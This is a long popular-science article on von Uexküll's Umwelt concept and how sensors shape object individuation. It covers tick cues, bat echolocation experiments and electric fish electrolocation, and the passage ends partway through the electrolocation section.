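# Umwelt and how sensors shape the things that animals and machines pick out

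## What is an Umwelt?

An animal's Umwelt is the part of its surroundings that it can sense and act on, organised by what matters to it. In everyday German the word means "environment". Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), an Estonian-German biologist, gave it the narrower sense and explained it to general readers in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934). He asked them to imagine a meadow in which each creature is surrounded by a bubble containing everything it can perceive. If we step into one of these bubbles, he wrote, much of the colourful meadow vanishes and what remains is connected in new ways.

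The idea helped to form ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour, and philosophers have argued over it ever since. It also leads to a question that biology shares with engineering. Bats find their way by echoes, some fish by electric currents, and some cars by laser light and radio waves. Observers with such different sensors might divide the same scene into the same things, or they might not. (Supporters of one recent proposal about when they would agree call it the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis.)

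Von Uexküll was close to the racial-nationalist writer Houston Stewart Chamberlain and signed the German professors' statement of support for Hitler in 1933. As Feiten (2022) recounts in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, he saw the Nazi rise to power as confirming his theory of the state as an organism.

### Surroundings, Umwelt and the functional circle

Von Uexküll contrasted the Umwelt with the *Umgebung*, the surroundings that an observer sees around the animal. A zoologist who watches a tick on a twig sees leaves, sky, a path, perhaps a dog. Most of this has no effect on the tick. Its Umwelt is, in von Uexküll's phrase, "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and the zoologist's first job is to find out which piece.

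Uexküll added that the surroundings are themselves a human Umwelt. Leaves and dogs are objects that a primate with good eyes picks out, so the zoologist is comparing one observer's world with another's and has no neutral list of objects to check either against. The English translations of his book can confuse readers, because the 2010 one translates Umwelt as "environment", while the 1957 one, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, keeps the German word.

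He proposed that the cutting happens through the functional circle, a loop that runs from an object through the animal and back to the object. It starts when a property of the object, such as a smell, gets past the animal's receptors, which admit a few influences and screen out the rest. The nervous system turns the stimulus into a sign, and the animal takes the sign for a property of something outside itself, much as people take blue to belong to the sky. This perceived property is called a perceptual cue (*Merkmal*). The cue sets off an action that changes the object or the animal's position on it. That change removes the cue, and a new cue can then start the next circle.

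*Theoretical Biology* (1926) describes an "enemy-circle" of the same kind, in which an animal may detect its enemy only by a smell or a slight movement, and responds by fleeing or defending itself.

The loop works only because the object holds together physically. The animal can sense one property of an object and act on a quite different one. For example, it may sense the smell of a mammal's skin and act on the resistance of a hair. Both properties belong to the same body, but the animal doesn't need to know that, so it can deal successfully with a thing without ever representing it as one thing.

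### The tick

After mating, the female tick climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her up. When a mammal passes below, the butyric acid from its skin glands makes her drop. If she lands on something warm, she has found a host, and she feels her way to a hairless patch, bores in and drinks. She climbs back up the twig if she lands on something cold, which means she has missed.

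Von Uexküll read this as three functional circles in a row. The smell makes the tick drop. She lands on the host's hair, and the touch of hair replaces the smell as the cue. Touch sets her running about until she reaches bare skin, where warmth replaces touch and she starts to bore in. (His story, unlike this analysis, places warmth slightly earlier, when she lands.) He wrote that only three of the hundreds of influences from the mammal's body become cues. He thought the poverty of this world was an advantage, because an animal with three cues and three actions can hardly go wrong.

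An observer sees one mammal that smells, has hair and gives off heat. On von Uexküll's account, the tick meets a smell, then a texture, then a temperature, and nothing in the three circles requires her to join them. According to Brentari (2013), in *How to make worlds with signs*, his theory allows for organisms that cannot unify different qualities in a single object at all.

He also reports that the Zoological Institute in Rostock kept ticks alive that had gone hungry for eighteen years. From this he supposed that time must stand still for a waiting tick. The eighteen-year figure is secondhand, but the account of the three cues does not depend on it.

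Later biologists have questioned the cues themselves. Each of a tick's forelegs has a small sensory structure called Haller's organ, which biologists long thought was mainly for smell. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, tested whether one part of it, a covered pit with a small opening, senses the infrared radiation that warm skin gives off. They released ticks of two American species in the middle of a metre-long box with a metal plate at each end, and heated one of the plates. With the plate at 30 °C, the ticks showed no significant preference. At 37 °C, 40 of 48 female lone star ticks finished within ten centimetres of the warm plate and one finished near the cold plate.

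The controls indicate that the ticks were responding to radiant heat. The preference disappeared when aluminium foil covered the plates, which stopped them radiating but still let them warm the air, and when wax plugged the opening of the pit. A plastic film that blocked air currents but let infrared through made no significant difference. From a metre away, 76 of 88 ticks set off at once towards a plate at 40 °C, compared with 45 of 88 when the plate was at room temperature. Carr and Salgado did not test the claim that a tick could detect a person four metres away, which is extrapolated from the width of a human torso.

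So warmth can guide a tick from a distance, whereas in von Uexküll's account it confirmed that the tick had landed. An earlier study had concluded that ticks ignore radiant heat, but its warm target was a tube wrapped in foil and then in cellophane. When Carr and Salgado rebuilt the arrangement around water at 37 °C, their thermal camera read the surface as 24.6 °C. The ticks in the earlier study had therefore had very little radiant heat to sense, which people could not have noticed by eye.

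Butyric acid's textbook role as a signal is not settled for ticks in general. *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller's Structure in Ixodidae Tick* (2025), a study of *Haemaphysalis* ticks, lists it among a few strong repellents. However, these are different ticks from the American ones, the result needs replication over more concentrations (as the study's conclusion accepts), and a smell that repels at one strength may attract at another.

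Static electricity may pull a tick onto its host, as well as the tick dropping from a twig. Animals pick up static charge, and England, Lihou and Robert (2023), in *Static electricity passively attracts ticks onto hosts*, tested whether that charge can pull a tick across an air gap. They put live nymphs (immature ticks) of the European species *Ixodes ricinus* on a grounded plate, three millimetres below a small steel ball. With 750 volts on the ball, a modest value for a furry animal, 15 of 20 ticks rose to it. With the voltage off, none of 20 did. Freshly dead ticks also rose to the ball, so the pull needs no response from the tick. Positive and negative voltages worked about equally well, which suggests that the field separates charge within the tick's body rather than acting on a charge the tick already carries.

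No one has tested whether ticks can sense such a field. It can carry a tick onto its host but, as far as anyone knows, is not a cue for the tick, so for now it illustrates the difference between surroundings and Umwelt. England and colleagues also report that vibration, radiant heat, the smell of a host and a sudden fall in light can trigger host-seeking in this species. Carr and Salgado had to breathe on their ticks before each run, because carbon dioxide starts the search. The idea of a limited set of cues still holds, but the list of three was too short, and any particular list is a hypothesis that experiments can overturn.

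### The oak tree

Near the end of the book, von Uexküll describes what a single oak is to a forester and to the animals that live in it. To the old forester, the oak is a few cords of wood, and he measures the trunk to find out how many. To a fox with a den among the roots, it is a solid roof. To an owl, it is a protective wall of branches, and the roots lie outside the owl's Umwelt. To an ant, only the bark matters, and its ridges and furrows are hunting ground. A bark beetle looks for food and lays its eggs under that same bark, and its larvae tunnel through the layer beneath.

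The forester picks out the oak as one object, while the animals pick out a roof, a wall, a stretch of rough country and a feeding layer. These do not add up to the tree, because they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Von Uexküll said that a list of all the properties the oak has for its inhabitants would be chaos. He still believed in a single, solidly built oak that carried all these roles and that none of its inhabitants could know.

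Uexküll's example of the fox and the tree roots is beautiful, but it is weak evidence. He supports it with drawings and natural history, and has no experiment showing that a fox treats the roots as separate from the trunk. The fox may see the whole tree and use only the bottom of it.

Von Uexküll's example also includes a little girl who sees a wicked face in the bark and takes the oak for a demon. Brentari objects that von Uexküll treats the difference between the forester and the girl as the same kind of difference as that between a squirrel and an owl, even though two members of one species rarely differ this much outside human life. The forester and the girl have the same kind of eyes and are presumably looking at the same trunk, but they interpret it differently.

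### Three claims under one word

Writers who use the word Umwelt often run together three claims that need different evidence.

An Umwelt depends partly on what an animal can detect. Animals have different sense organs, so a difference in the world that affects one animal may not affect another. For example, a tick with wax over its heat sensor walks around the box like any other tick but no longer prefers the warm plate.

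An Umwelt also involves how things matter to an animal. The same thing can have different uses for different animals, or for one animal at different times. Brentari retells von Uexküll's case of a hermit crab, which lives in an empty snail shell and carries sea anemones on top as a defence. A crab that has lost its anemones plants a new one on its shell, a crab that has also lost its shell tries to crawl inside the anemone, and a starving crab eats it. The crab's sense organs are the same in each case, and as far as anyone can tell, it picks out the same anemone each time.

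The remaining claim, and the main concern here, is that animals group what they detect into different units. To individuate something is to treat it as one thing, distinct from its background and from other things. A person looking at an oak in a hedge individuates the oak if she treats its trunk and branches as one thing that doesn't include the hawthorn beside it. Individuating differs from classifying, because an animal could put all oaks in one class and still have no settled view of where one oak ends.

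Whether two things are picked out separately or grouped as one can depend on the sensor. Von Uexküll describes an experiment by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber in which the two points of a pair of compasses are placed more than a centimetre apart on the nape of someone's neck. The person feels two touches. As the points move down the back at the same spacing, they seem to draw together until the person feels only one, because the skin there divides space more coarsely. Von Uexküll points out that eyes have the same limit. When an object is far enough away, it falls within a single visual element, and the eye can't distinguish its parts.

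Coarse senses thus force an animal to group some things together, because it cannot treat two things as separate if its senses don't distinguish them. Fine senses force far fewer groupings. An animal that can tell bark from leaf may or may not treat the tree as one thing, and a complete list of what it detects would not show which. Senses limit how finely an animal can divide the world but leave open how it does so within that limit. The oak example doesn't show how much they leave open.

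Some of the things an observer picks out pursue goals themselves, which makes their boundaries harder to draw. An agent boundary separates a system that acts towards goals from the environment it acts on. In the hermit crab example, a crab lives in a borrowed shell with an anemone on top. The agent might be the crab alone. It might be the crab with its shell, since the crab looks for a replacement when it loses the shell, or the whole moving assembly, since a predator has to deal with all of it. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of such boundaries.

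### Private worlds and public tests

Von Uexküll thought of the Umwelt as a world of experience, more than a list of cues and units. He took this framework from Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind supplies the form of experience, including space and time, so people know things only as they appear and never as they are in themselves. In a passage of *Theoretical Biology* that Brentari quotes, von Uexküll gives biology the task of extending Kant to the body's role and to animals' relations to objects. Feiten notes that von Uexküll meant this literally enough to trace our experience of three-dimensional space to the three semicircular canals of the inner ear.

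On this view, each Umwelt is private. A person has no access to the tick's Umwelt or to another person's.

Commentators disagree about how this fits with the "piece cut out" of the surroundings. If the Umwelt is a selection, someone must be able to see what the animal selects from, and Brentari argues that a Kantian cannot claim to see this. He reads the Umwelt as something the animal constructs. Feiten thinks von Uexküll used the word in two senses without always saying which he meant. The first takes the scientist's view from outside, where it makes sense to say that an animal's body selects features of its surroundings. The second takes the animal's own view, which contains only experience, and experience is not already in the world to be selected. Feiten's reading seems better because it explains why experimenters could adopt the first sense and continue their work while philosophers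 still disagreed about the second.

In 1948 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz saw a problem with the inside sense of Umwelt. If an animal has only its own signs, and nothing to check them against, then each subject is cut off in its own world. Brentari answers that evolution is a single process that connects all living things and their Umwelten. This partly solves the problem, since a tick whose cues had nothing to do with mammals would starve. But natural selection favours cues that work, and a cue can work without marking the edges of any object that a human would recognise.

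The best-known statement of the problem of privacy is *What is it like to be a bat?* by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974). Nagel argues that consciousness makes the relation of mind to body so intractable. An organism is conscious, he says, if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. He chose the bat because its main way of perceiving is so different from ours. Suppose someone imagines having webbed arms and poor sight, sensing the world through high-frequency sound, and spending the day upside down. This reveals only what it would be like for that person to live as a bat, as The Ethics Centre's short guide to the paper, also titled *What is it like to be a bat?*, explains. The person still can't know what it is like for the bat, and a physical description of the bat leaves this out too.

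An experimenter can accept all of this, because Nagel's argument concerns what experience is like, while a test of discrimination measures which differences change what an animal does. Von Uexküll made the same distinction at one point, when he wrote that he did not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick and recorded only that it serves as a cue. Carr and Salgado scored their ticks with an index, the number at the warm end minus the number at the cold end, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no preference. For the female lone star ticks at 37 °C it is 39/41, or about 0.95. That is good evidence that these ticks can tell the two ends apart, but it doesn't show how warmth feels to them, if it feels like anything.

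Grouping needs a more elaborate test than a choice between two plates. An experimenter can train an animal to pick out one object and then change it: divide it, push it against its neighbour, turn it round, or present it to a different sense. If the animal still responds after some changes but not others, the pattern is evidence of what it had been treating as one thing. This evidence is open to challenge, because an animal can pass the test by following a single cue that the change left intact. Ticks, for example, will bore through an artificial membrane and drink whatever liquid is behind it if the temperature is right, so someone who had only watched them feed on dogs could wrongly conclude that they recognise blood.

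## How does an echolocating animal tell one thing from another?

Bats and toothed whales, including dolphins, echolocate by calling and listening for the echoes. This is a form of active sensing, which means emitting energy and detecting what comes back.

Light from neighbouring points in a scene falls on neighbouring points of the retina, so the outline of an object is laid out there. The ear has no such layout, because its sensory surface sorts sound by frequency. *Auditory object analysis*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, points out that the features of an echo do not match the layout of the surroundings one to one. A bat therefore has to work out where things are, and where one stops and the next begins, from the timing, loudness and pitch of sounds.

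### Distance, direction and structure

A bat judges how far away an object is from the delay between its call and the echo. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so a call takes about 5.8 milliseconds to reach an object one metre away and return. Moving the object 17 centimetres further away adds about a millisecond. To convert the delay into a distance, the bat needs a value for the speed of sound, and Amichai and Yovel (2021) conclude in *Echolocating bats rely on an innate speed-of-sound reference* that bats are born with one.

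An echolocating animal judges direction mainly by comparing the sound at its two ears. If a bat's ears are 1.5 centimetres apart, a sound from one side reaches the nearer ear at most about 44 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the other. The head also blocks some of the sound from reaching the far ear. Bat calls have wavelengths of a few millimetres, much smaller than the head, so the difference in loudness can be large. The folds of the outer ear help the bat judge height, because they strengthen some frequencies and weaken others depending on whether the sound comes from above or below.

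An insect's structure is harder to hear. Its head, wings and abdomen each send back a small reflection, called a glint. *Simulated target search by bats using biomimetic SCAT biosonar model* (2026) explains that the glints merge into a single sound at the bat's ear. The sound's delay gives the insect's distance, and its spectrum (its strength at each frequency) depends on how far apart the glints are.

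Suppose an object has two equally reflective points, one a centimetre behind the other. The echo from the further point travels an extra two centimetres and arrives 58 microseconds later. The two echoes reinforce each other at frequencies where 58 microseconds is a whole number of cycles, and cancel where it is a whole number plus a half. If τ is the lag and f the frequency, the strength of the combined echo is proportional to |cos(πfτ)|, which is zero at 1/(2τ), 3/(2τ), 5/(2τ) and so on. For this object the zeros, or notches, fall at 8.6, 25.7 and 42.9 kilohertz, and then about every 17 kilohertz. A call that sweeps from 100 down to 20 kilohertz would come back with five notches in it.

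The bat thus hears depth as a spectrum, much as people hear the difference between two vowels sung on the same note. The notches are further apart when the points are closer in depth, and a separation of half a centimetre spaces them 34 kilohertz apart. Two points side by side, at the same distance from the bat, give no notches. If one point reflects more weakly than the other, swapping them doesn't change the strength at each frequency, so the spectrum alone doesn't show which point is in front. A bat can resolve some of these ambiguities by moving and calling again.

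This affects what counts as one object, because two glints blend only when they are close enough together. *A comprehensive computational model of animal biosonar signal processing* describes the limit in SCAT, a computer model of how bats and dolphins might process echoes. For short clicks, the interference disappears once the two echoes are more than 300 microseconds apart, or about five centimetres of depth in air. For the longer calls of bats, it persists at wider separations, but at 500 microseconds, or about nine centimetres, the notches are too close together for the model to detect, so it treats the two glints as separate targets.

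In the model, the duration of the call and the fineness of the hearing determine whether two reflections count as one textured thing or as two things, regardless of whether they come from one body. Two beetles a centimetre apart in depth could give the same notches as the head and abdomen of one moth, much as two compass points on someone's back can feel like one touch. Real bats may not experience a sudden switch between one thing and two, since they seem to place both kinds of information on a single scale of distance.

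Bats get useful information from these patterns. In early experiments, they learned to catch mealworms in the air and leave alone disks and spheres of similar size. *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations* (2024) reports that bats could distinguish targets by their texture and by structure hidden from view, and that their success was related to how much the targets' simulated echo spectra differed.

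### Insects that flutter

A leaf and a moth at the same distance can return similar echoes, but the moth beats its wings. Horseshoe bats' calls are suited to detecting these wingbeats because most of each call stays at a single frequency for tens of milliseconds. *Modulation of acoustic navigation behaviour by spatial learning in the echolocating bat* describes this constant-frequency part in the calls of Japanese greater horseshoe bats.

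When a bat calls with a long, steady tone, small changes in the echo are easy to hear. The leaves around an insect return a nearly steady tone, but the insect's wing raises the frequency of the echo when moving towards the bat and lowers it when moving away (the Doppler effect). With an 80-kilohertz call and a wing moving at two metres per second, the shift is about 930 hertz. At one point in each beat, the wing also faces the bat squarely and returns a brief, loud echo. An insect that beats its wings 50 times a second repeats this pattern every 20 milliseconds, so one 50-millisecond call catches at least two full beats.

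A bat's own flight raises the frequency of the echoes it hears. Horseshoe bats compensate by lowering the frequency of their calls, which keeps the echoes within the narrow band where their hearing is sharpest.

A bat can use flutter to pick out an insect without hearing its outline. A moth's beating wings give its echoes a rhythm that the foliage lacks, and the bat groups everything that shares the rhythm as part of the moth. When the moth lands and folds its wings, the rhythm stops, and a bat that depends on flutter can no longer tell the moth from the leaf it is sitting on.

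Bats whose calls are short downward sweeps have more trouble hearing flutter, because each call reflects off an insect's wings in roughly one position, but they can still hear some of it. *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats. Part I* measured how well such bats could hear a virtual target whose echo delay moved rapidly back and forth. The bats did not systematically change their calls as the movement became smaller and harder to hear.

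The background matters more when prey keeps still. *Acoustic shadows help gleaning bats find prey* suggests that a resting moth is easier to find on a smooth leaf, while a rough surface can hide it. Calm water helps the bat even more. Zsebok, Kroll and colleagues (2013) explain in *Trawling bats exploit an echo-acoustic ground effect* that water reflects a low-flying bat's calls away from the bat, so there is little background echo, and an insect on the surface returns a stronger echo than usual.

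### Smooth surfaces that sound like water or open air

A bat flying over a pond hears one strong echo from straight below and none from ahead. Lakes, rivers and ponds are almost the only large, smooth surfaces in nature, so this pattern is normally a reliable sign of water.

Greif and Siemers (2010), in *Innate recognition of water bodies in echolocating bats*, tested whether the echo pattern alone is enough for a bat to identify water. They put a smooth plate and a textured plate on the floor of a flight room and filmed bats flying over them. All 24 bats in the main experiment tried to drink from the smooth plate and ignored the textured one, according to Atlas Obscura's *Echolocation and Its Discontents*. One bat from each of eleven other species also tried to drink, for a total of 15 species. The bats tried to drink from smooth plates made of metal, wood and plastic.

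The Max Planck Society's *Ears tuned to water* (2010) reports that one species, Schreiber's bat, tried to drink from the plate up to a hundred times in ten minutes. Some bats landed on the plate by accident, took off and soon tried to drink from it again. In complete darkness the attempts rose from 100 to 160 in ten minutes, so the dim red light in the earlier trials must have given the bats some visual evidence that the plate wasn't water, though not enough to stop them.

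Bats don't need experience of ponds to respond to a smooth surface as if it were water. Greif and Siemers caught six young bats that could not yet fly and raised them indoors. When the bats began to fly, five tried to drink from a smooth plate, according to National Geographic's *How bats find water and why metal confuses them*.

Greif's doctoral thesis, *Sensory Ecology of Bats around Bodies of Water* (2015), adds that the echo pattern is necessary as well as sufficient. Bats did not drink at a spot where they had found water before if the pattern was missing.

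Greif and Siemers's bats had nowhere else to drink in the flight room, which may have made them seem more persistent than they are. In *Sensory Ecology of Water Detection by Bats*, Russo, Cistrone and Jones (2012) ran a version of the experiment at mountain cattle troughs in central Italy where hundreds of wild bats drink every night. They laid clear Perspex just above the water in one trough, or over half of a long one, and left the rest open. Bats of eleven species came to both surfaces in almost equal numbers. The 299 at the Perspex made 1,484 attempts to drink, while the 287 at the water made 407.

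Colour made little difference, since black Perspex did not deter the bats. Russo and colleagues also compared the calls that one species, the barbastelle, made when approaching Perspex and water, and found no difference.

However, these bats gave up much sooner than the ones in the laboratory. On average, a bat tried to drink from the Perspex 5.4 times before it left or moved to the open water, although one whiskered bat tried 45 times. The recognition seems to be fixed, but a bat can change its behaviour after a few failed attempts.

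As far as anyone can tell, these bats picked out the surface much as a person would but mistook it for water. When Greif and Siemers put the plate on a garden table, bats flew partly underneath it and still came back to drink from the top. This suggests that the bats' category of water contains very little. A person thinks of a pond as a body of water with a bottom, but the bats' response requires only a smooth surface that faces upwards, even one with air beneath it.

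Bats make a worse mistake when the same plate stands upright. A call that hits a smooth wall at an angle bounces away from the bat, so from a distance the wall returns no echo, just as a gap would. The bat gets an echo only when it is close beside the wall, where part of the call hits the surface squarely and comes straight back.

*Acoustic mirrors as sensory traps for bats* (Greif, Zsebők and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with greater mouse-eared bats. A sensory trap is a situation in which a normally reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful mistake. The researchers stood a metal plate, 1.2 metres by 2, against the wall of a dark flight room and gave each bat 15 minutes in the room. *Glass fronts can be acoustic illusions for bats* (Max Planck Society, 2017) reports that 19 of the 21 bats flew into the plate at least once and none tried to drink from it. When the plate lay flat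 on the floor, no bats collided with it and 13 tried to drink from it.

The bats avoided the upright plate in only about a third of their close approaches. On the approaches that ended in a collision, they called less often and spent less time in front of the plate, so they had fewer chances to hear the late echo from the side. Bats of three species also hit an upright panel in the wild.

Here the bats failed to pick out an object because they had no evidence of it until they were nearly touching it, and silence is usually good evidence of an open path. A bat with a better brain could learn to distrust silence from a large area, but it still could not hear an echo that had bounced away from it. People find dead and injured bats beneath glass buildings, although nobody knows how many die this way. Glass causes similar trouble for lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

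### Walls that bats detect and fly into

A bat can also hear the echo from a wall and still fly into it. The explanation involves another property of echoes, the sonar aperture, which is the range of angles from which an object's echoes reach the bat. It corresponds roughly to how wide the object looks. Large objects usually have a wide aperture and return strong echoes.

A bat does not recognize an object as large from the loudness of its echo alone. In an experiment described by the University of Bristol, researchers used a single loudspeaker to play bats the echo of a virtual object more than ten times larger than a real object in an earlier test. The bats did not try to avoid it. The researchers think this was because all the sound came from one point, so the echo was strong but had no width.

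Bats also don't always combine the cues they hear. In *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar?*, Heinrich and Wiegrebe (2013) tested whether bats combine an object's angular width with its distance to judge its true width, as people do when they see that a distant lorry is larger than a nearby car. A curved row of loudspeakers turned each bat's own calls into echoes from virtual objects. The bats learned to crawl towards an object spanning 23 degrees and away from one spanning 34 degrees, both 204 centimetres away. The researchers then moved the object with the smaller angle further away and the other one closer. In the most extreme condition, the object with the smaller angle was physically almost twice as wide as the other. All three bats that completed the experiment kept choosing the smaller angle.

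A control experiment showed that the bats could hear the differences in distance. They had both the angle and the distance but didn't combine them to work out width. This doesn't prove that they can't, because in training they had always got food by using angle alone. Heinrich and Wiegrebe also suggest that bats may judge true size only for familiar objects that matter to them.

Danilovich, Shalev and colleagues (2020), in *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus*, tested the combination of width and echo strength by flying bats down a corridor blocked by real objects of different widths and materials. Some were wide walls of foam, which returns only a weak echo. According to Tel Aviv University's *Why Do Bats Fly into Walls?* (2020), the researchers released dozens of bats, which flew into the large foam walls as if nothing were there.

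The bats' echolocation indicated that they had detected the wall, so its echo was apparently not too faint to hear. Bats typically make their calls shorter and more frequent as they approach something they have detected. The weakness of the echo alone was not the problem either. Danilovich and colleagues varied material and width separately and found that bats perceived objects correctly when echo strength matched width as it usually does in nature, with strong echoes from wide objects and weak echoes from narrow ones, but not when a wide object returned a weak echo.

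With the upright metal plate, the information reached the bat too late. At the foam wall, it arrived in time and affected the bat's calls, but the bat did not treat the echoes as coming from one solid obstacle. Danilovich and colleagues therefore describe the failure as one of perception. In the terms used here, it is a failure of grouping, because the bat had the width and the strength of the echo but did not join them into a single thing to avoid.

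The bats may instead have picked out the wall as one thing but taken it for something they could fly through, such as a thin spray of leaves. That mistake would be more like the one about water. A collision looks much the same in either case. On both readings, the bat can hear two cues and its response depends on how it combines them, so neither mistake is a failure of detection.

Young bats did not fly into the foam walls. Danilovich and colleagues found that pups are not bound to the natural pairing of an object's width with the strength of its echo, and that adults can quickly learn new pairings. So the adults had learned from experience to expect a pairing that holds for trees and rocks but not for foam, which has no close equivalent in the wild.

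This result shows, as the oak tree example could not, that at least some of the units a bat picks out depend on what it has learned about which properties go together, within the limits set by its hearing. A pup and an adult have much the same ears and calls, but the pup treats the wall as an obstacle while the adult flies into it. An adult can also change its response within a short time, without any change in its sense organs. Since most bats grow up among similar objects, they will tend to learn similar pairings, so agreement between two bats may come as much from their shared surroundings as from their shared sensors.

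Learning doesn't explain everything, because the young bats that had never met a pond recognised "water" at once. Still water sounds the same everywhere, and a bat that fails to find it will die, so natural selection may well have fixed the rule for recognising water and left others to be learned.

### Landmarks and hidden insides

Bats also use units much larger than an insect or a wall. A small bat's sonar reaches only about ten metres ahead (Tel Aviv University, *Eyes Wide Shut*), yet bats find their way around home ranges several kilometres across. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether bats can do this using echoes alone. They caught Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh about six grams, in Israel's Hula Valley, released them at various points within three kilometres of their roosts, and followed each flight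 in detail with small radio tags.

*Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (Max Planck Society, 2024) reports that researchers tracked 76 bats and interfered with vision, smell and the magnetic sense in some of them to find out which senses they needed to get home. Of the bats left with echolocation alone, 95 percent got home within minutes. Bats that could also see did better.

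The flights usually meandered at first and then headed straight home, which suggests that the bat had worked out where it was. Goldshtein and colleagues built a computer model of the valley to estimate what each bat would have heard, and found that bats tended to fly near features with high "echoic entropy", meaning that their echoes carry a lot of information. A tree, for example, returns a more complicated echo than a road, and a bat could use the difference to recognise a place.

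The model shows what information was available to the bats, but not how they divided it up. A bat might recognise a particular tree, or a sequence of echoes from half an orchard and a ditch, which has no single name in any human language. An earlier project, Tel Aviv University's *Large Scale Acoustic Based Navigation*, found that simulated echoes differ enough to distinguish fields, orchards and lakes, so a bat could hear differences between at least some large human categories. But a landmark only has to be easy to recognise and stay in place, so it doesn't have to be an object with clear edges.

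Another difference between dolphins and bats is that dolphins can get echoes from inside an object. The boundary between two materials reflects more sound the more they differ in acoustic impedance, which is density multiplied by the speed of sound. Air and flesh differ so much that only about a thousandth of the energy of a bat's call enters an insect's body, and nearly all of the echo comes from the outside. Water and flesh are closely matched, so most of the energy of a dolphin's click passes into a fish, and in many species the strongest echo comes from the gas-filled swim bladder. A dolphin's sonar may therefore detect a fish mainly as a bubble with some faint reflections around it, rather than as the outline with fins that a person sees.

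Trained bottlenose dolphins can also discriminate between hollow cylinders of the same outer size whose walls differ in thickness by less than half a millimetre. In a water-filled aluminium cylinder four centimetres wide with walls six millimetres thick, a click that reflects from the far side and returns crosses a wall four times. If the walls are a quarter of a millimetre thicker, the click travels through one more millimetre of metal and one less of water. Sound moves at about 1,500 metres per second in water and about 6,300 in aluminium, so this echo arrives half a microsecond earlier.

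This tiny change in delay also moves the notches in the spectrum, through the same interference that lets a bat sense the depth of an insect's body. For this cylinder, a notch near 100 kilohertz would shift by a little over one kilohertz.

Someone sorting such cylinders by eye would put them all in one pile, while the dolphin could sort them into two. It could do this by comparing the tone of two echoes, without representing a wall or an inside. Sorting them therefore shows that the dolphin can detect the difference, but not what it takes the difference to be. Tests in which an animal must recognise by eye something it has met only through echoes address that question more directly.

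## What counts as an object for an electric fish?

Electric fish surround themselves with a weak electric field and sense nearby things by how those things disturb it. Biologists call this active electrolocation. As Benda (2020) explains in *The Physics of Electrosensory Worlds*, the field crosses the few metres that matter almost instantly, so the fish, unlike a bat, has no echo delay to measure. It must work out what is in the water using only the pattern of voltages on its skin.

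### From discharge to electric image

Much of what biologists know comes from the elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which hunts small invertebrates at night in muddy African rivers. An organ in its tail, made of modified muscle cells, gives out electric pulses that last about 0.3 milliseconds and come 20 to 200 milliseconds apart, according to *Collective Sensing in Electric Fish* (Pedraja and Sawtell, 2023). Knifefishes in Central and South America evolved the same ability separately, and many produce a continuous wave instead.

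During a pulse, the fish's head is briefly positive and its tail negative, so current flows through the water between them. The pulse is less than one volt, and thousands of receptors in the skin register the voltage across the skin, as *Information Is Where You Find It* describes. An object that conducts better than water concentrates the current, so more of it crosses the nearest skin, while an object that conducts worse diverts the current. The pattern of voltage change that an object causes on the skin is called its electric image.

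A typical electric image has a peak in the middle and a shallow dip around it, like the profile of a Mexican hat, according to a review by Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), *Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration*. In *Active Electric Imaging*, Caputi, Aguilera and Pereira (2011) measured such images with two-centimetre cubes placed a few millimetres from the side of a South American knifefish. A copper cube raised the signal in the middle and lowered it around the edge, and a plastic cube did the opposite.

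Experimenters obtain an electric image by recording the voltages with and without the object and subtracting one from the other. A fish that comes upon a stone has only the pattern with the stone in it, so it needs some estimate of the pattern without it. Circuits in the fish's hindbrain help by predicting the signals caused by its own movements and cancelling them.

The image is also blurred because the skin has no lens to focus it. The fish's own body distorts it too. Caputi and colleagues measured the field around a copper cube, first along the jaw of a dead fish and then along the same line with the fish removed. The two measurements differed by up to 40 percent of the cube's maximum effect.

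### Conductors, insulators and things that vanish

For a small sphere in open water, there is a formula for the disturbance, which Du, Yang and Liu (2020) restate in *Research on the Recognition Performance of Bionic Sensors Based on Active Electrolocation*. Suppose the sphere has radius a and the fish's field around it has strength E. At a distance r from the sphere's centre, in the direction of the field, the voltage changes by

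k × E × a³ / r²

where k depends on resistivity (ρ), a measure of how strongly a material opposes current:

k = (ρ of water − ρ of object) / (ρ of water + 2 × ρ of object)

This version assumes that the field is uniform across the sphere and that the sphere doesn't store charge.

A perfect conductor has a resistivity of zero, so k is 1. A perfect insulator has a resistivity so high that the water's is negligible, so k is −1/2. A metal ball therefore disturbs the field twice as much as a plastic ball of the same size, and in the opposite direction. If the object's resistivity matches the water's, k is 0. Current then passes through the object as it would through water, and the fish can't sense the object this way, however large or close it is.

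Some prey come fairly close to this. In *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish*, Babineau, Lewis and Longtin (2007) modelled water fleas with a conductivity (the inverse of resistivity) of 0.0303 siemens per metre in water with a conductivity of 0.023, which gives a k of only about 0.1. Their model water plant, with a conductivity of 0.0005, has a k of −0.48 and is almost a perfect insulator.

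The knifefish in the model live in rivers with much purer water, where conductivity ranges from 0.00085 to 0.01135. The same water flea would have a k of about 0.92 at the lowest conductivity and 0.36 at the highest, so it would stand out more strongly in some rivers than in others.

A difference in size can also exactly offset a difference in material, because the disturbance depends on k multiplied by a³. In the model's water, a metal ball two millimetres across and a ball of water-flea material about 4.4 millimetres across would disturb the surrounding field in the same way. A fish would need another cue to tell them apart.

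### Distance, and the trouble with spheres

A strong image can come from a small object nearby or a larger one further off, so strength alone doesn't determine the distance. Blur is a better guide to distance. If an image has height A and width w, its steepest slope is proportional to A/w. Dividing the slope by the height leaves 1/w, which doesn't depend on the image's strength. Images spread out as objects move away, so a low ratio of slope to height means the object is far off.

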